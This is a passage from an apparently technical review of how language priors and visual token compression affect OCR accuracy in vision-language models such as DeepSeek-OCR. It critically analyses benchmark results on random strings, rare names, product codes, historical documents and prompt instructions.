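The results with absurd words are the best evidence that compression makes the model rely more on context. These words lowered precision by 11.2 points in Tiny mode but only 0.6 in Base mode, with the same decoder and sentences. In one sentence, DeepSeek-OCR turned "Squeaker" into "Square". The small loss in Base mode is consistent with the tests on shuffled Greek and Arabic sentences, where the print was also clear.

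Swapping letters still lowers the score by 4.2 points in Base mode. The model may therefore still rely on familiar spellings when it no longer needs sentences to make sense. Liang and colleagues show it correcting "ayreadl" to "already", but don't report how many of its errors were corrections like this.

Some of their other results should be treated with caution. They also shuffled all the letters in 5% or 10% of the words, but the tables for the two tests have identical rows for every text length and different averages. The rows seem to belong to the 10% test. The averages for Tiny mode, 81.8% and 76.7%, are plausible. Results for the longest texts are erratic because only about 12 pages had more than 1,300 tokens. In the longest group, Tiny mode scored 13.7% on ordinary text and 40.6% on the version with absurd words, a difference that is very likely noise.

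### The same test on other systems

Liang and colleagues also tested a range of other systems on the ordinary and random pages. The last column below gives the average number of vision tokens per page that Wei and colleagues list for some of these systems on OmniDocBench. That benchmark uses different pages, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

| System | Ordinary | Random | Drop in points | Vision tokens |
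|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, Tiny | 88.0% | 19.8% | 68.2 | 64 |
| Nougat | 96.8% | 37.9% | 58.9 | 2,352 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Small | 95.2% | 42.1% | 53.1 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98.1% | 46.9% | 51.2 | 3,949 |
| GOT-OCR2.0 | 98.0% | 57.7% | 40.3 | 256 |
| SmolDocling | 94.3% | 56.8% | 37.5 | 392 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Base | 97.9% | 61.7% | 36.2 | 256 |
| MonkeyOCR-3B | 97.4% | 80.0% | 17.4 | not listed |
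| PaddleOCR-v5 | 94.4% | 89.5% | 4.9 | not applicable |

PaddleOCR-v5 is a traditional pipeline, with one model to find the text and another to recognise it. Liang and colleagues conclude that such pipelines are much more robust than end-to-end models, which go straight from the page image to the text. Their evidence comes from PaddleOCR-v5 alone, because the other pipeline they tested, MinerU, treated the whole page as a single block and scored only 8.9% even on ordinary text. They also count MonkeyOCR as end-to-end, while Wei and colleagues list it as a pipeline. If MonkeyOCR is a pipeline, the two most robust systems in the test are both pipelines, and dividing the page before reading it may matter as much as having a weak language model.

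DeepSeek-OCR's precision on random letters rises with the number of vision tokens, but this pattern doesn't hold across systems. Qwen2.5-VL-7B probably had many times more tokens per page than GOT-OCR2.0, yet it did worse on random letters, so compression can't be the main reason for its 51-point drop. Qwen may have a stronger language prior, less training on meaningless strings, or both.

### A random page holds more information

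Liang and colleagues argue that the accuracy gap between ordinary and random text proves that most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy in its compressed modes comes from "linguistic hallucination, not visual recognition". But random text is harder to transmit through any narrow channel, even for a system that never hallucinates.

Information theory measures this difficulty in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. English carries roughly one bit per character, an estimate that goes back to experiments in which Claude Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter. The number is low because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. In random text with 26 small and 26 capital letters, nothing helps the guesser, so each letter carries:

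$$\log_2 52 \approx 5.7 \text{ bits}$$

A page of 4,000 random letters therefore holds about 22,800 bits, compared with 4,000 for a page of English of the same length. (Spaces bring the random page down slightly, to about 5.3 bits per character.) Dividing by the number of vision tokens gives the load on each one:

| Mode | English, bits per token | Precision | Random letters, bits per token | Precision |
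|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 16 | 97.9% | 89 | 61.7% |
| Small | 40 | 95.2% | 228 | 42.1% |
| Tiny | 63 | 88.0% | 356 | 19.8% |

By this measure, random letters in Base mode are a heavier load than English in Tiny mode, and precision is lower for them. Across all six results, precision falls as the load rises. This is weaker support than it seems, because we would expect fewer tokens and random text to each lower precision anyway. Only the comparison between English in Tiny mode and random letters in Base mode could easily have had the opposite result.

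The calculation also assumes that both pages have the same number of characters. Liang and colleagues say that the random pages matched the originals in length, but they don't say whether they measured length in characters, words or tokens. Random strings break into more tokens than English text with the same number of characters, so if they matched tokens, the random pages had fewer characters, perhaps half as many. Each random page would then have held about three times as much information as its English counterpart, instead of nearly six times as much.

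Bits per token reflects how much information the encoder has learned to store in each vision token and the decoder has learned to recover, rather than a physical limit. DeepSeek-OCR's decoder receives each token as 1,280 numbers, which at 16 bits each could in principle store 20,480 bits. But the encoder and decoder learned mainly from real documents, where preserving the difference between "pWxZCks" and "pWxZcks" was of little use.

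### Why subtraction exaggerates the prior's share

Subtracting the score on random letters from the score on ordinary text seems to give the prior's contribution. In Tiny mode, that would be 68 points, with the other 20 coming from the image. Liang and colleagues use similar reasoning when they say that priors inflate accuracy by 60 to 80%.

Suppose, however, that a blurred image narrows every letter to two equally likely candidates. A random six-letter string then has 2⁶, or 64, possible readings, and the system picks the right one 1.6% of the time. If the string is an English word, most of the 64 readings are gibberish, and a system with a good model of English will nearly always find the right one. Subtracting the accuracy on random strings from the accuracy on words credits the prior with about 98 percentage points and leaves less than 2 for the image. But the image has supplied 4.7 of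 the 5.7 bits needed to identify each random letter, and without it the system could only guess which word to write.

In this example, the prior turns incomplete visual evidence into a correct reading, which isn't what people usually mean by hallucination.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a similar subtraction in *ZeroSense*, a proposal for measuring how much text survives compression. They split a model's accuracy, *F*, into a part from guessing and a part from reading:

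$$F \approx F_{\text{prior}} + R \times K$$

*R* is the model's ability to recognise characters when the rendering preserves them fully, and *K* is the share of text that survives compression. To estimate *F*<sub>prior</sub>, they build pages with the same layout as ordinary ones but fill them with words to which a language model assigns very low probability in context. They then subtract the accuracy on these pages from the accuracy on ordinary ones. When this estimate is substituted into the equation, *F* cancels and *K* equals the accuracy on the pages of unlikely words divided by *R*.

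That ratio helps compare two ways of compressing improbable text. It doesn't measure how much of an ordinary page survives, because the equation adds the contributions of reading and guessing, while Bayes' rule multiplies them. Their pages are a fairer test than random letters because they use a normal vocabulary. Gao and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-OCR confused similarly shaped letters in incoherent strings even at high resolution, so some of its errors on such text are ordinary misreadings.

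Liang and colleagues' scoring may also exaggerate the collapse. They don't define precision. In one of their examples, the model read "qUtjpy pWxZCks" as "u'qtippy piwZckus", which gets both strings wrong but keeps most of the letters. If precision counts whole strings and letter errors are independent, a score of 19.8% on six-letter strings means the model got about 76% of the letters right. PaddleOCR-v5's 89.5% would likewise mean about 98% of letters right.

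Mixed case makes the test even harder because in many fonts, "c" and "C" or "w" and "W" differ mainly in size. In ordinary writing, a reader can usually work out the case from a letter's position in the sentence.

### Too few pixels or too few tokens?

PaddleOCR-v5's score shows that the random letters were legible in the images as rendered, but they may not have been legible after DeepSeek-OCR had shrunk a page to 512 by 512 pixels. Shrinking the image also reduces the number of vision tokens, so comparing Tiny and Base can't separate the effect of lower resolution from the effect of fewer tokens.

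Lee, Yang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) call this a double penalty in *Optical Context Compression Is Just (Bad) Autoencoding*. They compressed Wikipedia passages of 1,000 text tokens either through DeepSeek-OCR's vision encoder or directly, without making an image. One direct method averaged the vectors of neighbouring text tokens, and another used a small trained network. After training, DeepSeek-OCR's decoder had to reconstruct the passage from each compressed version.

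Simple averaging did about as well as the vision encoder at moderate compression. The trained network did better at every ratio, and its lead grew with compression. The methods used similar numbers of vectors, so that can't explain the difference. Some information was lost when the text passed through pixels, but the experiment doesn't prove that the shrunken letters were illegible, because the encoder may also have failed to extract everything that was still there.

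Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate legibility from capacity in *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* They gave DeepSeek-OCR images with more and more text and found three stages. Errors were close to zero at first. Over the next stretch, roughly a doubling of text length, two pages of the same length could give very different results. Beyond that, the model lost most of the text.

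In the middle stage, much of the error came from where the letters fell on the grid of patches. The researchers shifted each image sideways and down in steps of two pixels. For nearly all the badly transcribed pages, at least one position brought the normalised edit distance below 0.05. The decoder could therefore recover text it had seemed to miss, without any change to its prior. This isn't yet a practical remedy, because the researchers chose the best position by comparing the output with the correct text. No position helped on the longest pages.

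Zhuang and colleagues tested whether the letters on those pages had become too small to read. They pasted short texts (under 5,000 characters) and long ones (over 15,000) onto blank canvases of the same size, so that shrinking the images reduced all the letters equally. The model still read the short texts better. The researchers take this as proof that the long texts exceeded the capacity of the vision tokens.

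The test shows that letter size isn't the whole explanation. But when letters are the same size, a token covering a patch of text has to represent about as many characters on a short page as on a long one. Limited token capacity could therefore explain the result only if the encoder spread information about the text into tokens for blank areas, which is possible because its larger network connects all the tokens. The vision tokens may also have been adequate, and the decoder may have lost track of its position in the text during a very long transcription.

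Their formula for predicting failure doesn't settle the matter either:

$$Z = w_0 + a \log V + \alpha \log G$$

Here *Z* is the difficulty of a page, *V* is the number of text lines per patch and *G* is the number of characters per vision token. The other terms are constants fitted to the data. Zhuang and colleagues find that α is nearly twice as large as *a* (5.53 against 2.91) and conclude that load matters more than density. However, they fit a separate *w*₀ for each resolution, and each resolution has a fixed number of vision tokens, so *w*₀ includes any effect of that number. The fit shows how errors grow with text length at a given resolution, but not how much extra text an additional token would allow.

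Zhuang and colleagues also say that shuffling the text forced the model to rely on vision. But they shuffled large blocks, such as quarters of chapters from *Pride and Prejudice*, which left the sentences within each block intact. Their limits therefore apply to English text, where the model could still make full use of its language prior. The limits would probably be much lower for serial numbers or random letters.

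### When the loss matters

A compressed page can be good enough for one task but useless for another. Lee, Yang and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested a model on details such as names, dates and numbers in their Wikipedia passages, measuring the log-likelihood it gave the correct answer (closer to zero is better). Compression weakened the details but didn't erase them. The log-likelihood was −1.07 with the full text, −1.75 when the vision encoder compressed the passage about fourfold, and −2.23 at about ninefold. Keeping only the most recent text did worse, at −2.60 and −2.95.

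Two studies of computer code suggest that images preserve some kinds of detail better than others. In *Seeing is Coding* (2026), Gemini-3-Pro answered 79.5% of questions about code correctly from images compressed eightfold, compared with 74.8% from the plain text. *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?* (2026) found that images preserved a broad view of long programs but made individual symbols harder to recognise. The results are compatible if many questions about a program, unlike an exact copy of it, don't depend on every character.

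Liang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-OCR on four-option questions, where guessing would get 25% right. The model got about 20% right from page images and only 27.7% right from the full, uncompressed text. Liang and colleagues argue that compression had destroyed the meaning of the text, but the test mostly shows that the model can't answer questions, since Wei and colleagues hadn't trained it to follow instructions as a chatbot does.

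Studies of general-purpose models give better evidence on the difference between reading text and using it. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) reports that these models can recognise more of a compressed page than they can use to answer questions. The gap remains in larger models but closes when the model writes out the relevant passage. The paper's method, which combines this step with high resolution for finding the passage, doubled a model's accuracy on long documents compressed fivefold and tenfold. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (2026) likewise found that reasoning models could read compressed text but produced longer chains of reasoning about it, which used up some of the savings from compression. Working from their own transcription removed the extra reasoning.

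Transcription errors matter more when another model has to rely on the transcript. *LatentPress* (2026) describes a comparison in which DeepSeek-OCR converts page images back into text, and a separate language model answers questions from that text alone. If DeepSeek-OCR writes "Square" for "Squeaker", the second model can't check the image to find the mistake.

Other designs use more tokens only for the parts of a page that need them. *FocusVTC* (2026) trains a model to find the relevant part of a page at low resolution and then process that part at a higher resolution, so the whole page doesn't need a sharp image. The model could still miss an error if the blurred text looks like a valid word in a passage the model judges irrelevant.

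In tests by Liang and colleagues, every DeepSeek-OCR mode they tried had failed completely by the time a single image held about 10,500 text tokens.

Wei and colleagues suggest that some of this loss could be useful. They propose storing old parts of a conversation as images and gradually shrinking them, so that distant exchanges fade as human memories do. The absurd-word results suggest that as the letters blur, the decoder may return a different name, or an ordinary word in place of an unusual one, without leaving a gap to show that text was lost.

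## Which strings are most at risk?

In the Bayesian account, a printed string is at risk when a much more common string fits the marks almost as well. Such a string often exists for a rare surname but usually not for a serial number, so models should make different kinds of errors on the two.

### Four predictions

Suppose again that the image favours each printed letter at 32 to 1. The printed surname "Peres" differs from "Perez" by one letter, so if the prior makes "Perez" 100 times as likely, the decoder will favour "Perez" by about 3 to 1. If the printed word is "Paraguay", it is three edits away from "Uruguay", so the image favours it by about 33,000 to 1. Even if the context makes "Uruguay" ten times as likely, the decoder should still favour "Paraguay" by about 3,300 to 1.

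| Printed string | More likely alternative | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| Rare name or character | A common one that looks similar | The common one, even in fairly clear print |
| Country or full name | Another of the same class, often spelled quite differently | Rare in clear print, more frequent on damaged pages |
| Word in a less common language | A similar word in a dominant language | The dominant language's word, where letters are unclear |
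| Random code | None in particular | Slips in single characters |

### Rare names and rare characters

Chinese characters provide a good test because many rare ones closely resemble common ones. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on rendered sentences in 158 scripts. GPT-4.1 tended to write common Chinese characters in place of rare lookalikes. When the researchers told it the language and script and listed the characters in each image, the share of Chinese sentences with a character error rate of 5% or less rose by more than 20 percentage points. The list ruled out the common lookalikes without changing the image, so the model could evidently see enough to choose many of the rare characters. The gain is probably larger than the prior's effect, though, because such a list also reveals much of a short sentence.

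A language model is little help with names it has never seen. The best figures on this come from handwriting recognisers that aren't VLMs. *Reading the Registers of Honorius III without Manual Line Transcription* (Kovács and Luger, 2026) reports results on thirteenth-century papal letters. Adding a language model to rescore the candidates of the paper's best single recogniser lowered the word error rate from 9.4% to 8.7%. For words absent from the training text, mostly names, the rate barely changed, from 24.2% to 24.0%.

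These figures don't show whether the misread names turned into real words or names. *CHURRO* (2025), on transcribing historical documents with VLMs, gives an example of each outcome. A model changed "Suso" to "Süss", a real German word and surname, and "Birgittiner" to "Bisittiner", which is neither.

Names aren't always affected, either. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025) describes a test in which Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the entries of historical directories into columns. Using OCR output instead of a correct transcription barely changed its accuracy on first and last names but lowered its accuracy on occupations and addresses.

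The evidence that drug names are especially at risk is thin, although they seem an obvious danger because many brands have similar names. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on 200 handwritten Indian prescriptions. The models scored 47% to 58% on the table of medicines and 76% to 79% on everything else, but medicine entries had to be exactly right, while near misses elsewhere earned partial credit. In addition, most of the invented medicine entries were wrong guesses at a drug's active ingredient, which prescriptions rarely state and the models had to infer from the brand.

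A phone app for clinics in rural Bangladesh shows the risk more directly, because its prior is an explicit list of brands. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) reports that the app matched "Ipec Plus" to "Feplus", and a syrup called "Napa" to a morphine product. The app accepted a wrong match on only 2 of 89 test lines. But 26% of the medicine names doctors wrote weren't in its dictionary, so any match it accepted for them would be wrong.

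### One person or country for another

In the Uruguayan archive, Gardella and colleagues found that VLMs replaced people's names with other people's names, and countries with other countries, mostly where the print was clear. They infer that the models rely on what they have learned about which people and places tend to appear in such text.

By the calculation above, a model should almost never replace a name in legible print with one that looks quite different. But Gardella and colleagues also note that the substitutions are usually spelled much like the originals. Many may therefore be lookalikes that happen to belong to the same class, as "Perez" and "Peres" do. Others may occur when the decoder loses its place on the page and has little visual evidence for the next word. The examples come without rates, so we can't tell from them which cause is more common.

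VLMs also added names to lists, even where the text was clear. After 20 surnames, another surname is a very likely continuation, and the only visual evidence against it is the absence of text where it would be.

Such changes barely affect standard scores. An invented example is the 63-character line "The witness Carlos Peres travelled to Paraguay on 12 June 1976." The table shows how much each of three errors would add to the CER of this line and of a 2,000-character page containing it.

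| Error | Edits | CER of the line | CER of the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| witness → witncss | 1 | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| Peres → Perez | 1 | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| Paraguay → Uruguay | 3 | 4.8% | 0.15% |

The first error is harmless, the second makes a different man the witness, and the third gives the wrong country. A few wrong letters in a name barely change the CER of a whole page, because thousands of other letters are correct. At 1.72%, the best median CER in the Uruguayan comparison, a page of this length has about 34 character errors, enough to change Paraguay to Uruguay 11 times.

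*FinCriticalED* (2025) found the same weakness in scores for financial documents, where a high overall match with the correct text didn't guarantee that values, units and company names were right.

### Words from a dominant language

Surya, the OCR system that often transcribed unclear Spanish words as English ones, also corrected Spanish misspellings less often than the other VLMs. Gardella and colleagues suggest that a stronger prior for English could explain both results. This makes sense, because a model that mainly expects English would not strongly favor the correct Spanish spelling over the misspelling on the page.

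Models also tend to favor familiar scripts. In tests by Kargaran and colleagues, they often transcribed Gujarati as Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and Thaana, the script of the Maldives, as Arabic. Averaged over all models and scripts, 68.4% of outputs were in the wrong script, 12.5% were in the right one and 6.0% were empty. The rest were mostly repeated digits, punctuation or stray formatting. One model, dots.ocr, returned nothing 42.1% of the time, so models don't always substitute a familiar script.

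Most of these failures probably happen because the model can't read the letters, rather than because a prior overrules letters it can read. Telling GPT-4.1 the language, the script and the exact characters made no difference for 125 of 149 scripts, which suggests that it couldn't recognise their letters at all. When a model outputs Arabic or Devanagari instead, it is falling back on that script because it can't read the page.

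A larger language's influence is harder to measure when both languages share a script. *From Zero to OCR* (2026) warns that a recogniser adapted from Urdu or Arabic to Kashmiri, which uses a related script, keeps the earlier language's prior. A version of TrOCR that started from Arabic had a CER of about 79% on Kashmiri, while two other models trained on synthetic Kashmiri lines reached 41.2% and 47.6%. But the three models differ in design, so the Arabic prior may account for only part of the gap.

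Pages that switch between languages remain largely untested. Kargaran and colleagues didn't examine them, although models did well on Japanese, which mixes three scripts.

### Product codes

In the highlighted-word test by Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B copied 76.2% of the random strings exactly and came within two edits of another 17.2%, so most of its errors were small, as predicted. But it copied 96.4% of ordinary words exactly, which shows that a string can be at risk even when there is no likely word to replace it. If one character of a code is unclear, the other characters don't help the model identify it. A model that reads each character correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, will get about 90% of ten-character codes right.

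*Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (2026) argues that language-based correction methods fail on number plates and serial numbers for this reason. The prior can even do some harm. Liang and colleagues observed that DeepSeek-OCR tended to write syllable-like strings when transcribing pages of random letters.

Lee and colleagues also tested real codes by having systems list every ASIN, a ten-character Amazon product code such as B0CNSR37BD, in 150 PDF documents about product compliance. Five general-purpose VLMs worked directly from the page images. In the other setup, an OCR system transcribed the pages and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger language model, picked the codes out of the text. The table gives each system's F1, which combines the share of reported codes that were correct with the share of true codes it found.

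| System | Arrangement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR, then Claude | 99.1% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | OCR, then Claude | 98.4% |
| docTR | OCR, then Claude | 96.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Direct | 93.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR, then Claude | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | OCR, then Claude | 91.9% |
| Tesseract | OCR, then Claude | 86.4% |
| Gemma4-E2B | Direct | 77.6% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | OCR, then Claude | 74.5% |
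| Gemma4-E4B | Direct | 68.6% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Direct | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Direct | 35.3% |

The median F1 was 93.5% with a separate OCR step and 68.6% without one. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to the OCR step copying characters regardless of their meaning. But five of the seven OCR systems were VLMs, including the best two, so the gap doesn't show that VLMs are bad at reading codes. The models without an OCR step also had to find and list all the codes, with only a few billion parameters. A model that could read every code but left half of them off its list would score badly. Having Qwen3-VL-4B transcribe the pages for Claude would show how much of Qwen3-VL-4B's low score came from misreading.

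Lee and colleagues also found that systems whose error rates rose more on random strings in FaithC4 did worse on product codes (a rank correlation of −0.76 across the 12 systems). But random strings affected all five direct models more than any of the seven OCR systems, so the correlation partly reflects the difference between the two groups. It is −0.57 among the OCR systems alone and −0.60 among the direct models alone, and with so few systems neither figure is distinguishable from chance.

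Stronger models can do well on codes without a separate OCR step. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports an F1 of 96.7% for GPT-5 on bank cheque numbers, though this test also scores reading and extraction together. Models can misread ordinary figures even on clean pages. In an example from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), an extra digit in the transcription made a software timeout ten times as long.

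### Places, people and identifiers on the same pages

Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues compared types of string on the same documents by marking 5,209 names, places, dates and identifiers on the 175 Uruguayan pages (*Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription*, 2026). The table shows the share that appeared exactly right in the output of six of the systems they tested.

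| System | Places | People | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, ordinary mode | 90.7% | 84.9% | 79.2% |
| GLM-OCR | 89.5% | 56.6% | 27.8% |
| Surya | 83.4% | 53.3% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 80.4% | 40.2% | 28.2% |
| Tesseract | 65.5% | 44.3% | 35.4% |
| docTR | 64.5% | 53.0% | 70.1% |

All 14 VLM entries in the full comparison found more place names than any traditional engine, but only Qwen 3.6 in its ordinary mode found more identifiers than docTR. The Bayesian account predicts roughly this pattern, because the prior helps with familiar place names but not with arbitrary identifiers.

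The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. docTR often got accented vowels and the letter "ñ" wrong, which made it miss names of places and people but few identifiers. When Mariño and colleagues allowed two wrong characters per item, docTR rose from thirteenth place overall to fourth. VLMs may also have lost many names and identifiers by skipping or looping on long lists, since a single page could contain up to 375 marked items. The scores count a missing name, a name with one wrong letter and a different person's name as the same failure, so they don't measure how often a VLM replaced one person with another.

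The risk also depends on more than the type of string. GLM-OCR found only 27.8% of the identifiers on these microfilm scans, but it got 96.9% of the critical facts right in *FinCriticalED*'s financial documents.

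## How do the page, the genre and the prompt change what is read?

A decoder's language prior depends on the rest of the document. The same smudged word is probably "patient" in a hospital record and "patent" in a letter from an inventor's lawyer. Let *i* be the marks that make up one word, and *c* everything else the decoder has to go on, including the rest of the page and the user's prompt. The odds between two readings are then:

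$$\frac{P(a \mid i, c)}{P(b \mid i, c)} = \frac{P(i \mid a)}{P(i \mid b)} \times \frac{P(a \mid c)}{P(b \mid c)}$$

Suppose the marks on the page are 10 times as likely if the word is "patent" as if it is "patient", but "patient" is 200 times as common in hospital records. The decoder will favour "patient" by 20 to 1, which will usually be right but will be wrong when a record does mention a patent. If the print is sharp enough to raise the first ratio to 10,000 to 1, the decoder will choose "patent" even in a hospital record. This fits the tests in which shuffling the words on clearly printed pages made almost no difference.

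### Ambiguous characters and borrowed words

*Shape vs. Context* (2026) tests how context affects the reading of a shape drawn partway between two similar Japanese characters, *so* and *n*. When the shape appeared alone, a GPT model tended to read it as *so*, and a Gemini model was closer to chance. Both models read it as *n* more often when it replaced the *n* in a real word. Using the rest of the word is sensible here because the shape alone is ambiguous.

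Context may also have contributed when Qwen3-VL-4B answered with prominent words from elsewhere on the page in the highlighted-word test by Lee and colleagues. Besides "keto" for "health", it answered "innovation" for "Leonardo" in an article about disruptive innovation, and "robocalls" for "coverage" in a news story about robocalls. In these examples, it gave the same wrong answer whether the researchers had scrambled the letters, replaced them with look-alikes or replaced them at random. We would expect this if the model was reading the wrong part of the page, but the topic may still have influenced which wrong word it chose. Such errors may be rarer in full transcriptions, where the decoder works through the text in order instead of searching for one word.

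### One line, a whole page or several pages

*Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (Levchenko, 2025) tested whether surrounding text helps models transcribe 1,029 pages from eighteenth-century Russian books. The models received either the full page, one line at a time, or three lines with an instruction to transcribe the middle one. The table shows the CER for six of the 11 models tested.

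| Model | Full page | One line | Middle of three lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.36% | 9.35% | 7.83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.94% | 18.79% | 25.63% |
| Claude 3.7 | 7.32% | 5.63% | 7.35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.90% | 7.55% | 9.59% |
| GPT-4o | 9.23% | 23.75% | 11.93% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.94% | 8.98% | 14.95% |

Seven of the 11 models had a lower character error rate with the full page than with single lines, and nine had a lower word error rate. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 made more character errors with the full page but got fewer words wrong. Context may have helped them with most words while making the remaining errors larger, for example when they skipped a line.

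Eight of the 11 models had a higher CER with three lines than with one, which suggests that context is not all that matters. They may have copied parts of the neighbouring lines. A full page also gives the decoder more examples of the typeface, so its advantage may come partly from better visual evidence rather than a better prior.

Farazi and colleagues found a similar advantage for full pages over single lines in Arabic manuscripts, but the lines and pages came from different collections. Qwen2.5-VL's CER was 70.4% on the lines and 40.7% on the pages. Tesseract's CER also fell, from 69.2% to 51.0%, so the collection of full pages was probably easier to read.

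In *Judge a Book by Its Cover*, Gutteridge, Jackson and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to multi-page handwritten documents. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro page images, text from a commercial OCR engine, or both. The table shows the CER on copied English passages, the records of a British charity and the notes of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham.

| Input | Copied passages | Charity records | Bentham |
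|---|---|---|---|
| Each page image separately | 1.16% | 6.42% | 9.74% |
| All page images together | 0.70% | 8.20% | 9.88% |
| Each page image with its OCR text | 0.64% | 6.46% | 8.67% |
| First page image, OCR text of all pages | 0.65% | 5.83% | 8.56% |

Giving the model all the images together helped on the copied passages but hurt on the charity records. The model did about as well or better when given only the first page image. In one example, the first page showed that the OCR engine had confused "i" with "1", and the model used this to correct "in" on a page whose image it wasn't given.

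For those unseen pages, the model has only the OCR text, its knowledge of the engine's typical errors and its language prior. These seem to be enough for most English words, but they are of little help in correcting a name that appears only once. On five-page Chinese documents, the method had a CER of 12.61%, compared with 8.39% when the model saw every page image along with its OCR text.

### The type of document

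Medieval English court records show why some documents can't be read without a prior. The scribes wrote "i", "n" and "m" as one, two and three short vertical strokes. Six strokes in a row can stand for 24 different sequences of these letters, and the ink may not show which is right.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*, trained a CTC recogniser on these records and added a model of which words tend to follow each other. Training that language model only on the transcriptions used for the recogniser, roughly 60,000 words, reduced WER from 20.6% to 17.8%. WER rose by 1% when they trained it instead on a general Latin library of 215 million words. The images and recogniser were the same, so the difference must come from the language model. The records use a small, formulaic vocabulary, and a model trained on literature and philosophy predicts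 it poorly, even with over 3,000 times as much text.

A general-purpose model may also know a genre's formulas. Zhang and colleagues gave the recogniser's output, without the image, to Gemini 3 Pro for correction. WER fell from 17.8% to 11.9% overall and fell in 19 of the 20 test cases. In an additional example, Gemini correctly changed the meaningless "peris sit" to "provisum sit" ("it be provided"), a phrase that suits a legal text. But it also changed "ea" to "eam", which fits the grammar better, although the manuscript clearly has "ea" and the recogniser had read it correctly.

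Levchenko found that correction without the image consistently made transcriptions of Russian books worse. The books ranged from fiction to science, so a model had fewer fixed formulas to rely on, but the two studies also used different models and first drafts.

### Archaic letters in eighteenth-century print

Models can modernise old spelling, as Qwen2.5-VL did when it changed "Antient" to "Ancient". Levchenko found that they can also make a text look older than it is. The Russian books were printed in the Civil font, a typeface that Peter the Great introduced early in the eighteenth century, when he also removed several letters used in Church Slavonic. Some models put these letters back. GPT-4o did so in 59% of files, while Claude 3.7 and Qwen2.5-VL rarely did.

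The insertions followed patterns in the language. For example, the models tended to write the old letter omega in prepositions and prefixes, and the letter little yus in the endings of reflexive verbs. Church Slavonic books use these letters in similar places, so confusion between letter shapes is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Levchenko suggests that the training data mixes several periods without labelling them, so a model learns that such letters belong in "old" text generally. Claude models also modernised the spelling on the same pages, often dropping the hard sign at the end of a word, as modern Russian does.

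The prompt may have contributed. It described the page as coming from an eighteenth-century book but asked the model to preserve its "Old Russian orthography", and "Old Russian" usually refers to the medieval language. A model that took this wording too literally might add medieval letters.

Levchenko also tried longer prompts, in English and in Russian, that gave the book's title and year and listed letters to preserve. The Russian prompt reduced the CER of several models by up to 2 percentage points, while the English one sometimes increased errors. Only the Russian prompt mentioned Peter's reform and warned that certain Church Slavonic letters would be absent, so those details, rather than the language, may explain the difference. Testing a full English translation of the Russian prompt would show which mattered.

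### Telling the model not to correct

In the Bayesian account, asking for an exact copy should make misspellings more probable before the model looks at the word. In the earlier example, the prior favoured "problem" over "prbolem" by 10,000 to 1 and the image favoured "prbolem" by 1,000 to 1. If the instruction cuts the prior odds to 100 to 1, the combined odds favour "prbolem" by 10 to 1, and the model will write it. But it will also write "prbolem" when a smudge on a correctly printed "problem" produces the same marks. The instruction should therefore reduce errors on misspelled words but add errors on correctly printed ones.

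Lee and colleagues tested this by warning two models that the page might contain "typos, scrambled words, or random character sequences" and telling them not to fix anything. The last column below is the sum of the WER on clean pages and the increase from scrambling.

| Model and prompt | Clean WER | Added by scrambling | WER on scrambled pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, ordinary prompt | 0.29% | +2.04 | 2.33% |
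| Qwen3-VL-4B, no correction | 0.66% | +1.07 | 1.73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no correction, reasoning mode | 0.29% | +1.21 | 1.50% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary prompt | 0.25% | +1.48 | 1.73% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no correction | 0.34% | +1.04 | 1.38% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no correction, reasoning mode | 0.44% | +1.07 | 1.51% |

For Qwen3-VL-4B, the instruction nearly halved the error that scrambling added, but the total word error rate (WER) on scrambled pages fell by only 0.60 points because the model also made more errors on clean text. For Qwen3.5-4B, the added error fell by 0.44 points and the total WER by 0.35.

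The instruction also reduced the error added by random strings by about a third in both models. Random strings have no original word that a model is likely to restore, so the instruction must do more than prevent restorations. It may make the models more likely to write any improbable string. But the instruction described the test unusually well, and someone uploading an ordinary document wouldn't know what kinds of errors to mention.

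Turning on reasoning mode barely changed how much error scrambling added. Lee and colleagues infer that reasoning doesn't help transcription, but neither model produced any meaningful reasoning, so the test can't show that.

Qwen3-VL-4B's result on clean pages is odd, because switching on reasoning mode brought its WER back from 0.66% to 0.29% even though the model wrote no reasoning. The instruction may therefore harm accuracy on clean text less than the 0.66% suggests. Just two pages out of 500 with every word wrong would cause the whole increase.

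### Telling the model not to invent

Gardella and colleagues used a stricter prompt for the Uruguayan archive. They asked the models to preserve the spelling, told them "Do not invent missing text", and gave them the mark "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. Qwen 3.6 still corrected "avejas", and most of the models whose outputs are shown for an unreadable region filled it with plausible words.

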